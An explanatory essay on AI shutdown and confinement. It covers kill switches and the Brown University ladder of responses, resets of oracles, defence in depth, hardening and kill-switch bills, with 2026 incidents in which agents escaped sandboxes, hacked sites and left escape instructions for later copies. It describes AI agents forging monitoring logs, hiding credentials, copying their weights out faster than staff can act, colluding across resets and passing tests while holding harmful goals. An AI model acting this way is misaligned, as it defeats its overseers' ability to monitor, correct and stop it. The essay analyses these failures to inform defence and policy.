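A full shutdown has to stop every running copy. *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026) cites Bloomberg's explanation that large models run in data centres around the world, and that a company may not control all of them. Engineers avoid any single point of failure so that customers still get service if one site breaks down, but this also makes a shutdown harder. If a model runs at 20 sites and each independently has a 95% chance of stopping on command, the chance that all 20 stop is only 36%. For a 95% chance of stopping them all, each site would need about a 99.7% chance of stopping.

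### Six steps from watching a system to cutting its power

*Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), a report from Brown University's Climate Solutions Lab, arranges the possible responses to an out-of-control AI system as a ladder, with each step a backup in case the earlier ones fail.

| Step | Who would take it | Why it might fail |
|---|---|---|
| Notice the problem | The developer, or the company using the system | The system hides what it is doing, or nobody is watching closely enough |
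| Disconnect the system and cancel its passwords and other credentials | The developer or cloud provider | The system has credentials that nobody knows about |
| Shut down the model | The developer | Copies are already running on computers the developer doesn't control |
| Shut down the data centre | The data centre's operator | The operator refuses, doesn't answer or has lost control of its own systems, and a court order takes time |
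| Force network companies to cut the data centre off | Internet carriers, exchanges and the data centre's operator | Many private companies have to act, one missed connection is enough, and the legal powers are untested or unsuitable |
| Cut the electricity supply | The utility, grid operator or government | Backup power keeps the data centre running, or the system is using computers abroad |

To show how several steps could fail together, Colgan and colleagues imagine a mid-sized company that licenses a leading model and adapts it for commercial hacking work. The company runs the agent in a data centre that rents space to many customers. The licence sets rules for what the company may build but gives the developer no control over the agent or its computers, so the developer can't shut it down. Over several weeks, the agent breaks into a few hundred organizations, including utilities and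 hospitals. It creates new credentials under the company's own billing account, so nobody has a complete list to cancel. It also sends the company false activity logs, so the company's monitoring shows nothing wrong.

The data centre's operator could still switch off the right machines. If it refused, Colgan and colleagues think the realistic option would be a court order. They conclude that neither federal nor state officials could lawfully cut the electricity fast enough, and that doing so would be a weak safeguard anyway. In two recent events, data centres that lost their grid connection kept running on backup power. Officials would also have to find the right building. Running a model takes far less computing power than training one, so the possible sites are smaller, more numerous and less visible than those used for training.

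Officials might ignore the legal obstacles in an emergency that threatened the whole country. Colgan and colleagues chose a less extreme case, in which the system is dangerous enough to stop but not so dangerous that everyone would agree to set the law aside. Even if officials ignored the law, they would still have to find out where the system was running and turn off the generators.

Colgan and colleagues point out that a capable system could itself defeat several of the six steps that might stop it, by deceiving or coercing the people who would order a shutdown, or by taking over the computers that would carry it out. If each step had a 20% chance of failing and the failures were independent, all six would fail only about once in 15,600 cases. But if there were even a 5% chance that the system had defeated every step in advance, the chance of total failure would be at least 5%, however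 reliable each step looked on its own.

The ladder also depends on the system being unable to move quickly. Colgan and colleagues concede that pulling the plug is unlikely to work if a system can set itself up elsewhere faster than people can detect the move and order a shutdown.

### The automatic stop that didn't work

On 20 September 2026, OpenAI urgently had to stop an agent in training that was sending questions to an outside chatbot, although it wasn't supposed to have internet access. According to Stan, an alert went off about 12 minutes after the first question got through, and a staff member acknowledged it three minutes later. The training run should then have stopped automatically, but it didn't, and staff had to end it manually roughly two and a half hours after the alert.

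OpenAI noticed the problem much faster than in July, when it learned of the attack on Hugging Face only after a week, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The quick alert suggests that the better monitoring the company announced in August helped. But somebody at OpenAI knew about the problem for almost the whole two and a half hours, so poor monitoring doesn't explain the delay. Regular drills might have revealed that the automatic stop was faulty.

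This agent was working on an information-search task, and its questions to a chatbot were a fairly minor breach. A more dangerous system could do much more in the same time. For example, a two-terabyte model could send out a complete copy of itself in about 27 minutes over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection. At 2 gigabits per second, the transfer would take about two and a quarter hours, still less time than OpenAI took to stop the run. The system would first need access to its own weights and a place to run them. Such a large transfer ought to set off alarms, but they would help only if people could act on them before the transfer finished.

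OpenAI could still stop its models by hand. It paused all training, testing and tool use of its most capable models, and said it would never resume training this one. Kahn reports that the pause was to last until the company had confirmed its repair and tested the system further. He also reports that Transluce, an independent research firm, found evidence that an OpenAI agent may have tried to hack a cryptocurrency exchange on 19 and 20 September. OpenAI hadn't responded to his questions about this. If Transluce is right, the company may have had a second problem that weekend. When a shutdown depends on an alert, it can't stop activity that doesn't trigger one.

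### Stopping a system that has spread around the world

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) separates cases in which regaining control would be extremely costly from those in which it would be impossible. A system with copies running in many countries could belong to either group. Michael Vermeer, the RAND scientist who doubts that companies have good incentives to use a kill switch, examined what a government might do if such a system posed an immediate, catastrophic threat. His *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (2025) considers three drastic measures that one country could, in principle, take quickly and alone.

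One option is to release another AI system to fight the first. *How to kill a rogue AI*, a Vox article about Vermeer's work, describes his idea of "digital vermin", programs that would modify themselves, spread through computer networks, and could take up computing power that the rogue system needs. This would probably do the least damage of the three, but people might not be able to stop the second system either. A program that rewrites itself may also turn into something its makers never tested.

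Another option is to shut down large parts of the internet. Vermeer considered interfering with the protocols that route data between independent networks. If these failed, the networks would be cut off from each other. But the internet has so many cables and alternative routes that a complete disconnection may be practically impossible. Even a complete disconnection wouldn't stop the copies, which could keep running in their separate data centres and reconnect when the internet came back. Meanwhile, people would lose online banking and much of their ability to coordinate a response.

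The most destructive measure is to explode a nuclear weapon in space. The explosion would produce an *electromagnetic pulse*, a burst of energy that causes damaging surges in wires and circuits. In 1962, the United States set off a hydrogen bomb about 250 miles (400 km) above the Pacific, and the pulse put out streetlights in Hawaii, roughly 900 miles away.

One such explosion could not cover the whole planet, because the sharpest part of the pulse travels in straight lines and can't reach beyond the horizon. From a height of 400 km, the horizon is about 2,200 km away, and the area within it is about 3% of the Earth's surface. Covering the planet would take at least 34 explosions, and more in practice, because the circles would have to overlap and the pulse is weaker toward the edges. A government could use fewer if it knew which regions the copies were in.

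The pulse could also disable power grids, hospitals and water pumps across a continent, while the rogue system's data centre might survive if it had metal shielding. Other nuclear powers might mistake the launch for an attack. A government would therefore have to be almost certain of catastrophe before a pulse was worth using, and by then it might be too late to help.

The government would also have to identify its attacker. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise in which participants played senior US national security officials responding to a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents. One of their main needs was to establish who or what was behind the attack, because this would shape the international response. An AI system's attack might look like the work of a hostile state, and retaliating against that state could start a war without stopping any copies of the AI.

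In case people can't regain control of a rogue system, Gruetzemacher recommends investing immediately in resilience, so that the system has fewer weak points to attack. Better security for a power station, for example, would be useful even if nobody ever found the last copy of the system. Unlike Vermeer's measures, this security has to be in place before the emergency.

### Resetting an oracle after every answer

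People give up less with a reset than with a shutdown, because they can use the system again straight away. In their paper on oracles, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom discussed Toby Ord's proposal to reset an oracle routinely instead of waiting for signs of trouble. The operators load a saved copy of the oracle, ask it one question and keep the answer. They then erase everything the oracle has learned or worked out since they loaded it, and use the same saved copy for the next question.

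Resetting the oracle after each conversation prevents it from learning about its guards. It can't remember which argument almost worked, while the guards can remember that it tried. Suppose an oracle has a 0.1% chance of persuading its guard in the first conversation, and that practice adds another 0.1 percentage points each time. Without resets, it has about a 37% chance of succeeding at least once in 30 conversations. With a reset after each one, the chance stays at 0.1% per conversation, or about 3% over all 30.

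Resets also make it harder for the oracle to carry out a plan that takes several answers, because it doesn't remember how far it has got. But users may remind it. Someone who has received a pump design will probably include it when asking for a controller to run the pump. Supplying more background improves the answers, but it also restores more of the information that the reset erased.

Even without a reminder, the copies might work together, because they all start from the same state. A copy that designs the controller could predict what hidden flaw another copy would put in the pump and build the controller to exploit it, without the two ever communicating. This would require a very capable oracle that already had the goal of causing harm, but a superintelligence might be capable enough.

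Today's chatbots already work somewhat like this. Talking to a language model doesn't change its weights, so each new conversation starts from the same state unless the company has added a memory feature. Companies add these features because users dislike repeating themselves, which suggests that customers would press any developer that followed Ord's rule strictly to relax it.

### What a reset leaves in place

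Resetting one copy of a system does not affect the others. If the system has copied itself to a rented computer abroad, that copy keeps everything it has learned, and the operator may not know the copy exists. The same is true of any copy that someone else runs from published weights.

Records outside the system also survive, as the public messages in AISI's tests did. *OpenAI's rogue AI agents hacked a private company* notes that in July, an AI agent left escape instructions in OpenAI's software for later copies to find. A system that expected a reset could do this deliberately, leaving its plans wherever its next version was likely to look. It could also leave a program running on somebody else's computer to continue the plan without it.

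People also remember what the system told them. An engineer who has come to believe that the system deserves its freedom will still believe it after the reset, and may repeat the system's best arguments to the restored version. A reset also doesn't reopen the spare control room that an electricity company closed on the system's advice. If the company now relies on methods the system developed last year, restoring an older version that lacks them may even cause a blackout.

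Finally, a reset can't remove a goal that the system already had when the operators saved the copy. If a harmful goal arose in training, every reset restores it. Ord's oracle would begin each conversation with that goal, and the resets would only make it harder for the oracle to make progress.

To reset a system that learns on the job, the operators have to decide how far back to go. Suppose they have saved a copy every week for a year, and the system picked up a harmful goal at some unknown point during that time. If every week is equally likely, going back 26 weeks gives only a 50% chance of removing the goal. For a 90% chance, they have to go back 47 weeks and lose almost a year of useful learning. With a reliable test for the goal, they could check the copy from the middle of the year, then the one from the middle of whichever half contained the change, and so on, finding the right week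 in at most six tests. But if the system has learned to behave well during tests, copies with the harmful goal may pass, and the operators may restore one of them.

### What the law requires

As of early December 2026, neither the United States nor Britain has a national law that requires AI companies to keep a working kill switch. The most detailed American proposal is the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill in the House of Representatives. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it on 23 July, two days after OpenAI admitted its role in the Hugging Face attack.

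The bill would require a company to be able to stop its model from running, cut off all users and suspend individual accounts. The company would have to report a serious incident within 15 days of learning about it. The Department of Homeland Security could then order the company to restrict the model or shut it down. The company could appeal, but would have to obey in the meantime. It would also have to preserve the weights, so that a mistaken shutdown could be reversed.

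The bill defines a serious incident as any of four things:

- Something sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut the system down.
- The system does something its developer or operator didn't intend, and this kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage.
- The system hides an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- The system pursues a goal that its developer or operator didn't intend, for example by changing its own safety restrictions or getting access to its weights without permission.

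The sponsors seem to have thought about dependence. When writing the detailed rules, the department would have to consider whether a shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure, and whether to require companies to be able to move essential work to a backup system or an earlier version of the model. Moving to an earlier version is a kind of reset, and it would succeed only if that version could still do the essential work.

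Still, the bill might not have covered the attack that prompted it, because it excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing" and OpenAI's agents were taking a test. Tom's Hardware concluded that an identical event would probably not trigger the emergency power. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) adds that the bill applies to systems that companies offer to others, while one of the models in the July attack was unreleased. For the same reason, the bill would probably not have covered the agent that OpenAI struggled to stop in September. The exclusion is understandable, because testers have to provoke bad behaviour to study it, and companies might test less if every result led to a government order. A narrower exclusion could end as soon as a system affects anyone outside the test.

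The hacking agent in the Brown University example might also be exempt. The bill covers a model only if training it took more than $100 million worth of computing, and a company only if it made at least $500 million from the model in the previous year. The model's developer might meet both conditions but doesn't control the agent. The mid-sized company that does control it probably earns too little for the bill to apply. The department could change these definitions each year, so it could close this gap if it noticed in time.

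A company that defied an emergency order could face a fine of up to $20 million a day. The maximum fine would be nearly 15 times the daily income from a model that earned $500 million a year, but only about 15% of the daily income from one that earned $50 billion. In the second case, the company might prefer to pay while it argued in court. The government could also ask a court to enforce the order, but that takes time.

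Critics disagree about what is missing from proposals like this. Frazier (2026) argues in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* that it remains dangerously unclear who would use the switch, what it would shut off and when its use would be justified. Colgan and colleagues think that policymakers have concentrated on who should decide and neglected how anyone would carry out the decision. The second criticism fits Lieu and Moran's bill better, because the bill answers Frazier's questions in some detail but relies on the company to stop the model and does little to help if the company can't.

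The bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee in late November. Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the new members take their seats in January, when he will become chair of the House Democrats. Another House bill, the FRONTIER Act, deals with oversight of advanced AI more broadly. In its original form, it would stop states from imposing new rules on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting. On 19 November, one of its sponsors published a revised outline that would let states keep stricter laws, but did not publish the text of a new bill.

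Senator John Kennedy, a Republican, proposed the AI Emergency Button Act, which would leave the switch with the companies instead of the government. That avoids giving officials the power to close down a business, but it relies on a company to act against its own commercial interests. On 16 September, Kennedy asked the Senate to advance the bill by unanimous consent, which any single senator can block (The Express Tribune 2026, *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks*). Rand Paul, another Republican, objected (Touchberry 2026, *John Kennedy's AI ‘kill switch’ bill killed by Rand Paul*). The day before, Stanciuc (2026, *Sen. John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*) had reported that senators didn't expect progress on this bill or on two others, including Bernie Sanders's proposal to ban superintelligence.

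California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed an executive order on 18 September that tells state officials to promote a kill switch for the most advanced models and check regularly that it works. Two days later, OpenAI's automatic stop failed, the kind of fault that regular checks might catch. But the order instructs officials, and an executive order has less power than a law to make companies build a switch or let others test it.

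The British government rejected calls for a kill switch in September. The title of Hale (2026), *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences*, comes from a remark about systems "created in the US". That remark points to the main difficulty for any country acting alone. A British switch could stop copies running in Britain, but a company could keep running the same model in American data centres. This is a good argument for an international agreement but a weaker one against a national switch, since Britain might still need to stop a dangerous system running on its own soil.

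## What confinement can still do as a first line of defence

Shutting a system down is much easier while it runs only on computers that its operator controls. Confinement can keep it there for longer, which is a good reason to confine it even if Chalmers was right that a superintelligence would almost certainly get out. Defenders of confinement argue that it prevents many smaller disasters and gives people time to head off larger ones, though few promise that it will hold forever.

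### Accidents, delays and tests

Confinement works best against accidents. Suppose an agent working on copies of a hospital's records inside a sandbox misreads an instruction and deletes what it takes to be old test files. The hospital loses nothing. Even a mediocre barrier is enough here, because the agent isn't trying to get around it. Strict isolation would also have prevented the 2026 break-ins that began with an internet connection somebody had left open by mistake.

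When a system is trying to get out, a barrier that eventually fails may still delay it long enough for somebody to notice. If the operators have a 20% chance each day of spotting the attempt, a barrier that holds for one day gives them a 20% chance of catching it in time, and one that holds for ten days gives them an 89% chance. The delay helps only if the operators are looking. In July, OpenAI's models were loose on the internet for several days before the company realized, according to Center for AI Safety's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic*.

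Confinement also lets developers study a system before they release it. *The AGI Containment Problem* (Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy, 2016) calls for a container for testing AGI (artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with roughly human ability across most tasks) when nobody yet knows what it can do or what its goals are. Its example is a system trained only to get the highest possible score in *Super Mario Brothers*. The system finds bugs in the game, as human players have done, and uses one to set its score to 2,147,483,647, the largest number the score field can hold. It then finds that it can score higher still by breaking into the computer that is running the game. By then, getting past a barrier has raised its score twice, and it may be on a server from which it can discover the internet. Ten years later, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face for much the same reason.

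The tests that would show whether a system is safe to test may themselves be unsafe. Babcock and colleagues also wanted the results to be trustworthy, which takes more than disconnecting the computer. The system must not be able to alter the records of its own tests or leave anything on the hardware for the next one. Experiments running side by side must not be able to communicate. OpenAI's sandboxes failed this requirement when agents began leaving each other notes.

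### How far its supporters would rely on it

Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom thought that operators should always use physical barriers, but that these would not be enough to make an oracle safe. They still considered an oracle a better starting point than an unrestricted system. Keeping an oracle contained and its answers accurate is simpler than making a free agent safe, and some ways of shaping a system's goals work better when it is already confined.

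Stuart Russell made a similar recommendation in his 2019 book *Human Compatible*. If superintelligence were only a decade away, he would begin with an isolated oracle, because it is simpler than a general-purpose system and people would have a better chance of controlling it. But his long-term hope is for machines that are unsure what people want, like the robot in the off-switch game.

Bostrom was more sceptical. He regarded capability control as temporary and supplementary, since people would have to get a superintelligence's motives right unless they planned to confine it forever. But temporary confinement can still be useful. If developers have a 10% chance of getting the motives wrong, and a badly motivated system has a 30% chance of escaping before they discover the mistake, confinement reduces the chance of a hostile system getting loose from 10% to 3%.

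The strongest barriers interfere most with a system's development and use, so Babcock and colleagues proposed matching containment to the system. Light containment, such as putting the off button where people can reach it, is about as much trouble for developers as adding a software library. Medium containment noticeably slows the work or the system. Heavy containment severely limits the system's usefulness, for example by letting it answer only a few multiple-choice questions. They thought light containment was enough for the AI research of 2016 but probably not for systems that had shown they could improve themselves. Beyond some level of intelligence, they would not let people hold conversations with an untrusted system. At a higher level still, they would handle even its log files with great care.

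A sliding scale like this only works if developers can tell how capable a system is, and a system may hide some of its abilities. It also depends on developers tightening the barriers as systems improve. The UK AI Security Institute has found that frontier models are becoming harder to oversee, which strengthens the case for tighter barriers.

All the evidence so far comes from systems below superintelligence, and barriers also help most against those systems. Suppose a system must defeat three unrelated barriers. If its chance against each is 10%, its chance of defeating all three is 0.1%. At 50% each, that rises to 12.5%, and at 90% to 73%. Barriers that almost always stop today's agents might therefore fail most of the time against a much more capable one.

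### Several barriers with one weakness

Security engineers call the use of several barriers *defence in depth*. Babcock and colleagues recommended it because an AGI might discover flaws nobody knew about, and they considered no single mechanism good enough. Ideally, the system can't start attacking an outer barrier until it has broken the inner ones, and each break gives the operators a chance to notice and shut the system down.

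The calculation above holds only if the barriers fail independently. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a single weakness, such as a password that opens everything, would let the system past all three. The total chance of escape is then 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.001, or about 5.1%. That is about 51 times as high as before, although each barrier is just as strong against a direct attack.

| Arrangement | Chance of escape |
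|---|---|
| One barrier that fails 10% of the time | 10% |
| Three independent barriers, each failing 10% of the time | 0.1% |
| The same three, with a 5% chance of a shared weakness | 5.1% |
| Five such barriers, with a 5% chance of a shared weakness | 5.0% |
| Three such barriers, with a 1% chance of a shared weakness | 1.1% |

Adding two more barriers here barely reduces the risk, while cutting the shared weakness from 5% to 1% removes nearly four-fifths of it. An operator with money for only one improvement should therefore look for weaknesses the barriers share before buying another barrier.

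A superintelligence trying to escape would also look for a weakness shared by all the safeguards, because exploiting it would take far less work than defeating each one separately. Accidents don't search for weaknesses, so for them the figure of 0.1% may be about right even when a shared weakness exists. But a capable system that wants to get out will probably find the weakness if there is one, so the relevant figure is the 5% chance that it exists.

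*Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?* (Green, 2026) describes an example from the OpenAI incidents, in which separate agents shared a single permitted outlet.

The shared weakness may also be a person. If one administrator can change the settings on all three barriers, a system that persuades or tricks that administrator doesn't need to break any of them. Babcock and colleagues thought it more important to defend against routes like this, where a system gains control through its output, than against ordinary software flaws, because these routes reduce the number of effective barriers. Splitting authority among several people helps for the same reason that independent gatekeepers do.

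### False confidence, and pressure to open the box

A barrier can make people careless. Suppose a sandbox cuts the chance of a serious accident from 1% per test to 0.1%. If developers feel safe enough to run 2,000 tests where they would otherwise have run 100, they should expect two accidents instead of one. Developers also switch off some safeguards for hacking tests, so a sandbox that fails during one releases the model in its most dangerous form.

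Every safety measure carries some risk of this, and giving up the measure is seldom the best response. Operators could instead test their barriers. Babcock and colleagues suggested putting a human security researcher in the AI's position and seeing how far the researcher gets. An escape would show that the barriers have a problem, but operators would learn less from a failed attempt, because a superintelligence might succeed where a human expert didn't.

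The loss of usefulness is harder to answer, because a system confined strictly enough to be safe may not do what people built it to do. For this reason, some companies leaned toward weaker isolation even after the summer's break-ins. Insurance Journal's *AI Firms Debate Putting Cyber Tests Online After Model Hacks* (2026) reports that specialists were debating whether to connect their sandboxes to the internet, after technology firms had kept such environments isolated for a generation. They wanted to learn what the models could do under real conditions. Realistic tests are more useful, but an accident in a connected sandbox can hurt people who never agreed to take part. Companies could run the most dangerous tests offline and accept some loss of realism.

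Once a system is in everyday use, its owners also have money at stake. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes how limits loosen. The company now routinely gives Claude enough access to take down one of its internal services, which it would have "rejected out of hand" a year earlier. Its developers get more done with this access. Anthropic reports that better safeguards and training have steadily made failures less likely, but that the damage a failure could do keeps growing.

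Loosening the limits on a more reliable system can be reasonable, but reliability is easier to see than potential damage. Suppose the chance of a serious failure over a year falls from one in 100 to one in 1,000, while the possible damage rises from $1 million to $100 million. The system is ten times as reliable, but the expected loss has risen from $10,000 to $100,000. Staff would probably notice the improvement long before they saw a failure. Doing without the system also means giving up more and more over time. Anthropic gives this as the reason for adopting it, but it is also an early form of the dependence that makes a shutdown difficult.

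Rules that apply to every company would reduce the competitive pressure to relax limits, but companies would still want to get more out of systems they have already paid for.

### The systems that nobody confines

Kaj Sotala, a Finnish researcher on AI risk, has a different objection, that even perfectly confining one system does nothing about others left unconfined. He complained that the best-known papers on the subject, including those by Chalmers, by Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, and by Babcock and colleagues, discuss whether people could contain a superintelligence and leave the impression that doing so would be enough. People new to the subject usually hear that they can't box something cleverer than themselves, and then argue about whether that is true. Sotala finds the point about other systems much more convincing.

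Vinge remarked that competition favours machines with fewer rules, but confinement also becomes less likely to hold everywhere as more organizations own a superintelligence. If ten organizations each have an independent 95% chance per year of keeping their own system confined, the chance that all ten stay confined is about 60% after one year and 8% after five. Confinement can fail without any system outwitting a guard, since one owner might release its system deliberately to get ahead, and another might be a criminal group that never wanted a barrier.

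Some people who work on oracles reply that they only ever expected confinement to last while one project was ahead of everyone else, perhaps for six months. The project would use that time to make the world safer with its confined oracle, which might, for example, help work out how to give a more powerful system good motives. The plan is coherent, but it depends on a lead that may not exist, since the leading companies' models have recently been close in ability. It could also give one project enormous power over everyone else, which may explain why its supporters rarely advertise it.

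Confinement can still be useful to the organization that uses it, despite Sotala's objection. A laboratory that contains its own experiments removes one source of danger, even if other laboratories don't contain theirs. Dealing with the danger from those laboratories requires either common rules or some way for people to protect themselves from a system that is already loose.

### Whether people could harden everything else

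The second kind of protection, often called *hardening*, puts barriers around the things a system might attack instead of around the system. If it worked, it would answer Sotala's objection, because a well-protected power station would be safe from anyone's AI, including models that criminals run from published weights.

Michael Vermeer, who also studied the drastic options for fighting a rogue AI, is hopeful about safeguards against a superintelligence. *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable*, which he wrote with Heitzenrater, summarizes a RAND report whose central hypothesis is that people could make such safeguards reliable. Vermeer and Heitzenrater accept that no defence will be perfect, but they argue that even a superintelligence has to obey the laws of physics and mathematics, so engineers can base defences on those laws.

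In one thought experiment, two people, Alice and Bob, want to exchange a message that an AI called AIvan is trying to read. The more capable AIvan is assumed to be, the more defences Alice and Bob add. They move their keys offline, shield their equipment so that it doesn't leak radio signals, and adopt codes designed to resist quantum computers. Finally, they use a *one-time pad*, a key of truly random numbers that is as long as the message and that they never use again.

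A one-time pad is an example of a limit that intelligence can't overcome. Suppose Alice wants to send the digit 7 and the next digit of the key is 5. She adds them, drops the tens from 12, and sends 2. Bob subtracts 5 from 2, adds 10 because the result is negative, and gets 7. AIvan sees only the 2, which could stand for any digit from 0 to 9, because each of them would produce a 2 with exactly one key digit. All ten key digits were equally likely, so AIvan learns nothing about Alice's digit from the 2, and more computing power wouldn't help.

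AIvan could still try to get the key from Alice or Bob. Vermeer and Heitzenrater argue that persuasion is uncertain and that each attempt risks exposing the attacker. People can also split a secret so that AIvan would have to persuade more than one of them. If the secret digit is 7, one guard could hold a randomly chosen 3 and the other the 4 to add to it, and neither would learn anything about the secret from their own number. The aim is to make every attack slower, harder and more likely to be noticed.

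Critics of the RAND report point out that people have already defeated several of the safeguards it recommends. Stuxnet, a computer worm discovered in 2010, damaged machinery at an Iranian uranium plant whose control computers were not connected to the internet. Code-breakers often succeed by tricking the people who hold the keys. The critics see no reason to expect defences that humans can beat to hold against a superintelligence. They find requiring several people's consent more promising, but doubt that anyone could apply it everywhere it is needed. Water, food, nuclear weapons, biological laboratories and self-driving cars would all need protection, and reviewing and improving all that security could take years. That may be too slow if AI advances quickly, and a superintelligence might also attack using science that people have not yet discovered.

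The critics are right about the scale of the task. RAND's best example is unusually easy, because Alice and Bob only have to keep a secret. A water company has to keep the water running, so its pumps must accept commands from somebody, and anyone who can impersonate that person can misuse them. But the objection about human attackers is weaker than it seems. Stuxnet got into one plant after what was probably years of preparation, and most attacks on well-defended sites fail. Hardening looks achievable for a short list of things that could kill millions of people, such as laboratories that hold dangerous viruses, but much less achievable for a whole economy.

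Today's AI systems may help with the work. On 27 August 2026, more than 100 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed an open letter calling for a worldwide effort on computer security (Crellin, 2026, *Tech giants urge global response to AI cybersecurity threats*). In OpenAI's *A call for collective action on cyber defense*, they warned of a "limited window to strengthen cyber defenses" and argued that AI already helps defenders repair flaws that have accumulated for years. Some signatories sell the AI that defenders would buy, but their argument is reasonable, because defenders can use today's models to find and fix flaws in their own software before attackers exploit them with later models.

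Defenders would have to be thorough, because an attacker needs only one flaw. Suppose a system has 100 serious flaws and its defenders repair 95 of them. If an attacker has an independent 30% chance of finding each of the remaining five, the chance of finding at least one is still 83%. With only one flaw left, the chance would be 30%.

### The scientists' call for an international body

The break-ins of 2026 brought confinement back into public debate. On 13 October, a group of 420 scientists, including Hinton, Bengio and many specialists in computer security, published *An Open Letter on AI and Cybersecurity from the Scientific Community* (2026). One signatory, David Lie of the University of Toronto, said that scientists in both AI and computer security had been worried about models breaking containment during tests (*Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international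 AI regulator*).

The signatories made three recommendations. Organizations that develop, test or deploy models capable of cyberattacks should immediately adopt strong containment, starting with *airgapping*, which means disconnecting the models from the internet. An international body should set standards for safer ways of giving such models more access and keep a record of containment failures. Organizations should have to report those failures to the body, which would eventually make them public.

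The first recommendation is heavy containment in Babcock's sense, at least for models whose work depends on being online. This conflicts with the companies' growing wish for realistic tests. The scientists make airgapping the default, so anyone who wants to relax it has to justify doing so. The reporting rule could matter just as much, given how long Google kept quiet about its model's break-ins.

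Reuters' *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards* (2026) notes that six leading companies had signed a voluntary White House accord on AI safety a month earlier, with no formal means of enforcement. The scientists argued that voluntary commitments were not enough. They did not explain how the international body they proposed would make a company or a government comply, which will probably be the hardest part to negotiate. Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, had already suggested an international "technology stability board" to regulate tests and releases and collect incident reports. Canada had a direct interest because an AI agent had tried and failed to hack the website of its national library and archives, according to The Canadian Press' *More damaging AI hacking incidents to come unless changes are made* (2026). The European Union's technology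 chief, Henna Virkkunen, considered the EU's existing AI Act sufficient.

LeCun, who did not sign, has argued that the recent incidents mainly reflect engineering failures rather than a threat to human existence, according to Reuters. He and the scientists who signed disagree less than it seems, because they wrote that one could see the incidents as "an irresponsible lapse in standard cybersecurity practices". They wanted better alignment as well as stronger sandboxes, but people can want a laboratory to disconnect a model it is teaching to hack without believing that a superintelligence is coming.
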